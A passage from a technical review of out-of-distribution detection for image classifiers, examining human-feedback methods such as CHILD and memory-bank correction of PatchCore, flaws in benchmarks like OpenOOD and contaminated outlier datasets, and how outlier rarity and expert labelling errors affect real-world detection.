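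CHILD lowered the average FPR95 from 72.63% to 60.26% and raised the average AUROC from 75.53% to 81.85%. The main comparison includes a version with randomly chosen images, which had an FPR95 of 71.00%. That makes CHILD's selection rule look very valuable, but this version also lacked the stronger shift. A separate test used random images with the full score update:

| FPR95 | No feedback | Random images, full update | CHILD |
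|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 | 85.37% | 70.02% | 67.74% |
| Skin-40 | 75.72% | 82.03% | 73.73% |
| NCT-CRC | 51.31% | 17.89% | 22.36% |
| BreakHis | 78.13% | 80.14% | 77.24% |
| Average | 72.63% | 62.52% | 60.26% |

Random selection achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in FPR95. Its average AUROC was 81.39%, less than half a percentage point below CHILD's. It was clearly better on NCT-CRC, where Ye and colleagues suggest that the images near the boundary were sometimes too similar for the detector to learn much from them. AHA, which does retrain the model, likewise got most of its improvement from having labels at all.

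There is still a case for targeting feedback, because random feedback made detection worse than no feedback on Skin-40 and BreakHis, while CHILD improved detection on all four benchmarks. But its gains on those two were only 2.0 and 0.9 percentage points, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Nearly all of CHILD's average gain came from the other two benchmarks.

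More labels would probably not help much. On ISIC-4, AUROC was already close to its maximum with a budget of about 1%, and budgets above 5% brought only marginal gains.

An FPR95 of 60% is also still high, and it isn't guaranteed to stay there. CHILD's labels can't guarantee it because they come from a narrow range of scores. Physicians never review outliers that score well above that range, so the labels can't be used to estimate how common those outliers are.

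### Correcting a memory of normal products

In factories, the person who notices a detector's mistakes is usually a quality engineer who can't retrain it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a method that lets the engineer correct the detector directly. The engineer gives one yes-or-no answer per image about whether the product is defective.

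The method builds on PatchCore, a detector that stores features of small patches from images of normal products in a memory bank. It divides a new image into 784 patches and measures how far each is from its nine nearest neighbours in the bank. The most distant patch determines the image's score, so a small scratch is enough to flag a whole product.

If the engineer says a flagged product is normal, the method adds its patches to the bank, so similar products look less unusual. If the detector has missed a defect, the method removes five stored patches close to one of the image's patches, which should make similar defects stand out more.

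Adding every patch can be harmful when the bank already covers normal products well. The recommended version therefore has a novelty gate, which adds a patch only if its distance to the nearest stored patch exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is the median of this distance for normal images, measured before any corrections. For example, if the limit is 3.0 and four patches have distances of 1.2, 2.9, 3.4 and 6.0, only the last two enter the bank.

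Abbas and colleagues used 15 categories of products and materials from MVTec AD, a standard inspection benchmark. They repeatedly split each category's test images into a pool for corrections (70%) and a held-out set (30%). The table shows the AUROC on held-out images for seven categories, averaged over 20 splits.

| Category | Before corrections | Change without gate | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
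| Toothbrush | 82.6% | +14.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Metal nut | 90.0% | +9.8 points | +8.9 points |
| Zipper | 87.7% | +5.4 points | +5.1 points |
| Screw | 87.0% | +4.0 points | +4.8 points |
| Pill | 92.8% | −2.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Transistor | 96.2% | −2.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Grid | 86.6% | −4.7 points | −3.1 points |

Five of the 15 categories were already close to 100% and had almost no room to change. Without the gate, held-out AUROC fell in six of the other ten, four of them by a statistically significant amount. Yet AUROC on the correction pool rose in all six. Once a normal image's patches are in the bank, the detector compares the image with its own patches, so the image looks normal. An engineer who checked only the reviewed images would think the detector was improving while it got worse on new ones. Operators need a separate set of labelled images that never enter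 the bank, and labelling them is part of the workload.

The gate removed the harm in every category except grid. The gains warrant some caution because Abbas and colleagues deliberately used a modest version of PatchCore that left room for improvement. Its average AUROC was 93.4%, compared with 99.6% for the best published version.

### Why random order did as well as active querying

Abbas and colleagues compared choosing the next image at random with active querying, which chose the image whose score was closest to the threshold. They found no significant difference in the final AUROC for any category.

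Active and random querying both chose only from images that the detector had classified wrongly, identified using the benchmark's labels, so the comparison doesn't show that any image is as good as another to review. In many categories the engineer eventually reviewed all the errors, so both rules corrected much the same images in a different order. Order can matter if reviewing stops early. For metal nuts, active querying reached its best result after 4 reviews on average, and random querying after 9.

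With about 13 labels, the toothbrush detector reached a held-out AUROC of 97.2% when the engineer reviewed its errors, but only 90.1% when the labels went to random images from the pool. A factory can find false alarms by inspecting flagged products, but the inspector also has to look at the real defects among them, so the label count understates the work. Missed defects are harder to find, but this hardly matters here because correcting false alarms alone produced the whole improvement.

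Corrections for missed defects had almost no effect. Abbas and colleagues also tried storing confirmed defects in a second bank, much as CHILD stores outliers, but this lowered the AUROC by 22.6 points for pills and 29.9 for screws. This may be because a yes-or-no label doesn't identify which of the 784 patches shows the defect, so normal-looking patches could enter the defect bank too.

The method is most useful for new production lines. When the detector started with only ten normal images per category, corrections significantly improved detection in 12 of the 15 categories. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with the full training set. This took up to 90 reviews, which is a small budget in absolute terms but not as a share of the inputs. For screws, the correction pool had only about 112 images.

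Such a small bank is also vulnerable to labelling mistakes. With ten images it holds just 78 patches, and one defective product labelled as normal could add as many as 784 more. The simulated engineer never made this mistake.

### What a guaranteed FPR would cost instead

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 images, including 2,000 outliers, and its detector matches CHILD's average performance. Physicians label 500 images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector flags about 1,200 images and accepts about 1,200 of the outliers. Someone should presumably check the flagged images too, so the total workload could reach 1,700 images.

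Once it had enough labels, the adaptive threshold of Vishwakarma and colleagues would instead hold the FPR at 5%, which would cut the number of accepted outliers to a twelfth, leaving 100. But because the score is so weak, it would also flag most ID images. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 81.85% implies a TPR of only 36% at that FPR. The expert would then review about 7,000 flagged images and, at a sampling rate of 20%, another 600 accepted ones, for a total of three-quarters of all images.

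A better score would reduce the number of reviews, but not to 5% of the images. Even a perfect detector would flag all 2,000 outliers, and sampling 5% of the accepted images would add 400 reviews. If only 2.5% of the images were outliers, the total would still be about 740. The start-up phase would add more. At the original 20% outlier rate, 500 random labels would contain only about 100 outliers, far fewer than are needed to set the first safe threshold.

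With a budget of 500 labels, a hospital can still measure the FPR roughly if it picks the images at random. Random selection reduced CHILD's average improvement only slightly, and the hospital can test the detector on each image before adding its label to a cache. With 100 outliers in the sample, an estimated FPR of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If only 2.5% of the images were outliers, the sample would contain about 12, and the standard error would be 14 points.

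## How the detectors are tested

Most of the results in the earlier sections come from the same kind of test. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and hold out some of its images. They mix these with images from another dataset, such as SVHN, which serve as the outliers. The detector scores every image, and the researchers report AUROC and FPR95, usually averaged over several outlier datasets.

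These tests take little work because nobody has to label the images. Each one counts as ID or OOD according to the dataset it came from. But the results are only meaningful if the OOD dataset contains none of the classifier's classes and the detector's developers did not use it beforehand. Published tests have often broken both conditions.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared the tests in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 prescribes the following datasets.

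| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

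ImageNet-1K is the usual set of 1,000 classes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that needs less computing, and ImageNet-800 contains the other 800 classes. Zhang and colleagues made TIN-597 by taking the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to the CIFAR classes.

Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a detector can't easily separate them by the style of the photographs.

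The benchmark's main rule is that the outliers used for training, choosing settings and testing share no classes. The 2022 edition lacked this rule, and some of its training outliers belonged to the same classes as its test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. ImageNet-1K has no training outliers because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect images that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

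### Outlier exposure on the benchmark

The table shows AUROC, averaged over each group of outliers and three training runs. The third column covers strong methods that use no auxiliary outliers. They range from temperature scaling, which only divides the logits by a constant, to RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise an image's rotation.

| Test | MSP | Strong method without outliers | Outlier exposure |
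|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 92.7% (RotPred) | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 85.7% (G-ODIN) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 94.5% (NPOS) | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure performs better than the rival method in every near-OOD comparison but worse in every far-OOD one. On the far outliers of ImageNet-200, it is even slightly worse than MSP. Choosing a different rival for each row favours the rivals, since an operator would have to choose one method in advance. Even so, these results are much less impressive than those of 2018, when the same method reduced errors on almost every kind of outlier.

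Zhang and colleagues think training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of ImageNet classes, which would explain the large gain on the near outliers of CIFAR-100. In a 2018 test with varied web images as training outliers, outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier recognise CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

AOE, the 2026 method with softened targets, improved the FPR95 on ImageNet-200 by only about two percentage points.

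No method in the benchmark is best on every test. ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 85.2% for MSP, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 75.3%, compared with 88.0% for MSP. A developer who chose a method from CIFAR results alone could therefore easily choose the wrong one for large photographs.

### Test outliers that contain known objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked whether the usual outlier datasets for ImageNet-1K contain only outliers. They counted how many of 400 random images from each dataset showed an object from one of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes.

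Some of these images belong to a category that overlaps with a known class. For instance, the Places dataset has a "hayfield" category, and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. Others contain a known object by chance, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

The last column below shows what a perfect detector would score. At a TPR of 95%, it would accept 95% of the images with known objects, and each accepted image would count as a mistake.

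| Outlier dataset | Images with known objects | Measured FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

If $c$ is the share of images with known objects and the detector treats them like other ID images, then

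$$\text{measured FPR} = c\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-c)\cdot\text{true FPR}$$

A detector with a true FPR of 30% would have a measured FPR of 57% on SSB-hard. The errors also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned the Species dataset by removing images that contained known objects, the FPR95 of one network fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

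A better classifier can get a worse result. One test image showed a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. An older network wrongly classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted this as a success.

SSB-hard matters most here because OpenOOD v1.5 uses it as a near-OOD set. Under the same assumption as in the formula, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard and 100% on a clean dataset, or about 90% on average. The best near-OOD figure that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet-1K is 82.2%, which is about 8 points below that maximum rather than 18 points below 100%. SSB-hard was put in the near group because of its apparent difficulty, some of which must come from its known objects.

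These counts use a strict definition that not everyone would accept. If the operator cares only about the main subject of a photograph, the flying fox is an outlier whatever is in the background, and "orange" is a wrong answer. The overlapping categories are harder to defend as outliers, because a photograph of a hayfield contains hay under any reasonable definition.

### Cleaner outlier datasets

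Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and displayed a classifier's five best guesses next to it to help them remember the thousand known classes. They left out any image if it was unclear whether it showed a known class.

*ImageNet-OOD* is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its makers took the images from ImageNet-21K, which also contains ImageNet-1K, so that the outliers would differ from the ID photographs only in class. They dropped all living things because the category system handles them inconsistently. They also dropped classes that people can't tell from a known class in a photograph, such as violas when violins are known.

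For *ImageNet-OOD*, researchers spent 20 hours choosing the classes and six hours on a final review of the images. The review allowed about two-thirds of a second per image, so they may have missed some objects from known classes in the background. NINCO is probably cleaner, but *ImageNet-OOD* is better for separating the effect of a new class from the effect of a new photographic style.

The older datasets remain in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as reliable but also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, even though a fifth of ImageNet-O's images contain known objects.

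### Training or tuning on the test outliers

Overlap between the training and test outliers makes a detector look better than it is, as the WOODS experiments on house numbers showed. CIFAR-100 is part of 80 Million Tiny Images, so a developer who trains a detector on the unfiltered collection and tests it on CIFAR-100 may be testing it on pictures it was trained on.

Even the OpenOOD rule leaves some connection between the outliers used to choose settings and those used for testing. Its CIFAR tests use 20 Tiny ImageNet classes to choose settings and the remaining classes as test outliers. The classes differ, but the photographs come from the same source and have the same format. A setting that suits this format will improve test results even if it doesn't help the detector recognize new classes.

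Large pretrained models such as CLIP raise a similar problem, since their training data may include the test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 makes an exception to its training rules for such models.

Choosing settings with the test outliers has the same effect as training on them, though it is less obvious. Zhang and colleagues name four earlier papers that chose settings this way. When Zhang and colleagues used separate outliers to choose the settings, three methods from those papers had lower AUROCs than MSP (88.0%) on the near outliers of CIFAR-10: ODIN had 82.9%, the Mahalanobis distance 84.2% and OpenGAN 53.7%. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the lower AUROCs, but OpenGAN's result is hardly better than chance.

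In most research on OOD detection, the people who design a method also test it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a stricter process from safety engineering, in which independent testers verify a model with data that its developers never had during training.

### Reacting to style instead of class

Zhang and colleagues exclude LSUN-R and TIN-R, two sets of resized photographs, because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. The main AHA experiment still includes LSUN-R as one of its five outlier datasets. Without it, the average FPR95 would rise from 3.5% to 4.4% for AHA and from 19.3% to 24.0% for SCONE. AHA would still have the lower average, but including LSUN-R makes both methods look better than they should.

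Detectors also react to harmless changes in known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* demonstrates this by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the bird, but the new version ranked almost 40% lower under two modern scores, VIM and ReAct. The paper also reports that, among images about equally far from the training data, the modern detectors responded more strongly to drawings and other renditions of known classes than to new classes.

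The usual test uses only ID images that look like the training data, so it doesn't measure how detectors handle images of known classes that look different. OpenOOD v1.5 adds a "full-spectrum" version, in which distorted and redrawn images of the known classes also count as ID. On ImageNet-1K, this change lowered the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 percentage points.

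The full-spectrum test also has a weakness, because it counts a flagged ID image as a false alarm even when the classifier mislabelled it. The classifier labelled only 54% of these ID images correctly. A detector that flagged exactly the mislabelled images would be very useful, but its false-alarm rate would be 46%.

### Counting wrong answers instead of new classes

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, propose instead that a detector should accept an input if the classifier's answer is right and reject it if the answer is wrong, whatever the reason. For example, it should accept a slightly noisy photograph that the classifier labels correctly and reject an ordinary one that the classifier gets wrong.

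The usual test penalises detectors for rejecting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. A ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. To reach a TPR of 95%, a detector that accepts all the correctly classified images must also accept 79% of the misclassified ones. This requirement hurts MSP's results most because MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores.

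When Zhu and colleagues counted all ordinary images as ID, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.5 percentage points worse than that of GradNorm, a score that uses the network's gradients, but it was 16.6 points better when they counted only the correctly classified images as ID. Which detector ranks higher therefore depends on whether misclassified images count as ID.

Zhu and colleagues then measured the share of wrong decisions with 45 classifiers and eight test datasets, which included new classes, distorted images and ordinary images. No method consistently beat MSP by much. With the VGG19 classifier and a threshold that accepts 99% of the correctly classified training images, the error rate was 31.8% for MSP, 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for VIM. At a stricter threshold that accepts 95%, ReAct did slightly better than MSP (21.2% against 21.8%).

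The rule suits an operator who only wants to avoid wrong answers. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car's traffic-sign reader, which may fail on a Chinese sign or on a rare European sign with few training examples. The usual test covers only the first kind of failure.

However, the rule makes "OOD" depend on the classifier. Retraining can change whether the same photograph counts as OOD, so an expert can't judge it without knowing the classifier's answer. The measure also combines two kinds of error into one number, and that number depends on how many new classes the researchers put into the test. Someone who wants to discover new diseases or species still needs a separate test for new classes.

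Another way to decide how much distortion a detector should tolerate is to measure how well people recognise distorted images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) ranks distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy compared with undistorted images, and divides them into four groups on this basis. If people can no longer recognise the object in an image, it makes little sense to penalise the detector for flagging that image.

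### A test on apple leaves

General benchmarks may be a poor guide to how detectors perform in a particular field. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah tested six methods on a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). Shah used 1,600 ImageNet-O images as training outliers and tested the detectors on images of cars, textures and flowers. The table shows AUROC.

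| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Five yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy penalty | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| WOODS | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 91.6% |
| Explicit OOD class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

The detector with an explicit OOD class, also called a reject class, was almost perfect. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it uses labelled outliers. But outlier exposure used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers, so the labels aren't a good reason to exclude the reject-class detector.

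The two methods differed in other ways, though. For outlier exposure, Shah trained the finished leaf classifier further at a low learning rate. For the explicit class, he started again from a network trained on ImageNet and replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, which had already helped a great deal without any outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues had earlier found almost no difference between the two methods under matched conditions, so the advantage on apple leaves probably comes at least partly from the training.

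The outliers were also very easy to detect for a network already trained on ImageNet, which includes many vehicles. Shah calls the flowers near-OOD, but an apple grower is more likely to photograph a leaf with an unfamiliar disease. Shah removed several rarer classes from the original dataset to simplify the task. Using some of them as outliers would have made the test much harder and more relevant.

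Some of the figures also need checking. The paper's table gives MSP an AUROC of 41.5% on flowers, which is below chance, but the text gives 58%, which is above it.

The study is most useful for its account of what went wrong in training, which benchmark tables usually leave out. Training from scratch with outlier exposure was unreliable on this small dataset. With a high learning rate and a large weight on the outlier loss, the network's predictions became uncertain for the leaves as well as the outliers. WOODS was even harder to train. One of its penalties grew until accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to cap it.

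### How rarity changes the result

Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of outliers than most systems would encounter. OpenOOD's test for ImageNet-1K has 45,000 ID images, and just one of its outlier sets, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on this proportion, but the share of flagged images that are really outliers does.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier, and the detector catches 95% of outliers with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs:

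| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs are outliers, or about 2%. An expert would review more than 50 false alarms for each real outlier. In general, if π is the share of outliers, $D$ the share of them that the detector catches and $A$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

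$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)A}$$

This detector is already better than nearly all those in the benchmark. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC is 99%. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 95% of outliers, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which requires an AUROC of 99.96%. That increase of about one percentage point would reduce the number of false alarms from 4,995 to 95.

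The rarity of outliers also affects methods that learn from experts. In tests by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the adaptive threshold needed about 354 confirmed outliers before the detector could accept anything. At one outlier per 1,000 inputs, an expert would have to review roughly 354,000 inputs first. They tested outlier shares as low as 2.5% and used 20% in their main experiments.

### What a test of expert feedback needs

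A detector that learns during deployment needs a different kind of test, because its behaviour depends on the order of the inputs. Researchers should present the inputs in order, record each decision before the expert's answer can change the detector, and choose the settings without looking at later inputs.

Labeling takes the expert's time, so the results should count every input the expert reviews, both at the start and among the flagged inputs. Competing methods should get the same number of labels. Otherwise, a method might do better only because it had labels. The outliers should also change during the test, since changing outliers are the main reason to keep an expert involved.

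The table compares four of the studies from the earlier sections with this list.

| Requirement | Vishwakarma and colleagues | Yamada and colleagues (ASAT) | Bai and colleagues (AHA) | Ye and colleagues (CHILD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in time order | Yes | Yes | No, all wild inputs available at the start | Yes |
| No use of later information | Yes | Partly, settings tuned on OOD data in advance | One round of labelling before the test | Yes for labels, but not for the FPR95 threshold |
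| Labels counted as a cost | Indirectly, through the TPR | Yes, in a test on artificial scores | Yes, fixed budget | Partly, flagged images not included |
| Baselines with labels | Only variants of the same method | Yes, the adaptive threshold alone | Yes, other selection rules, but not SCONE | Yes, random selection, but not the other detectors |
| Outliers that change | Yes, once | Yes, once | No | No planned change |
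| Source of the labels | Benchmark | Benchmark | Benchmark | Benchmark |

AHA uses a complete collection, which is reasonable if a developer retrains the model only occasionally. Even then, it would be better to label inputs from one month and measure the errors in the next, because the published test can't show whether the benefit lasts.

CHILD handles the labels correctly, because each label affects only later images. But FPR95 normally uses a threshold that researchers find after the run, when they know which images were in-distribution, whereas a hospital has to decide about each image on the day it arrives. Fixing the threshold rule in advance and counting the outliers that the detector accepted would be more informative.

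The two studies with adaptive thresholds count real decisions and come closest to matching the list, but their outliers change only once, exactly halfway through a run of 100,000 inputs. In a hospital, new kinds of outlier might arrive gradually, disappear and return. Yamada and colleagues call their long averaging window "a more optimistic performance metric".

### Benchmark labels in place of experts

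All four studies use benchmark labels in place of feedback from a human expert. These labels are available instantly and always count as correct. Ye and colleagues describe them as a controlled substitute for physicians. Such a test can compare methods fairly, but it doesn't measure how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree or whether they become careless after dozens of false alarms.

Ishida and colleagues worked with two supernova specialists to search a fixed catalogue for unusual objects, so their study didn't test a detector that has to accept or flag each new input.

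Human labellers had already checked the outlier dataset OpenImage-O for known objects, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found them in 4.9% of the images, which gives some idea of how often people get this judgement wrong. The task is difficult because a reviewer has to rule out a thousand classes. A physician who knows a dozen diagnoses well may do much better, but rare diseases can also look very similar.

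An error rate of this size would matter for an adaptive threshold. If 4.9% of the inputs that the expert calls outliers are actually ID, a detector that accepts 80% of ID inputs and 5% of outliers would have an estimated FPR of 8.7%.

Researchers could include the expert's labeling mistakes in their simulations. They would need one error rate for ID inputs that the expert labels as outliers and another for outliers that the expert assigns to a known class, because only the second kind of error hides outliers that the detector missed. Errors should also be more common on near-OOD inputs. Changing labels at random would put errors on easy images that no expert would get wrong, and would make the simulated mistakes look less harmful than real ones.
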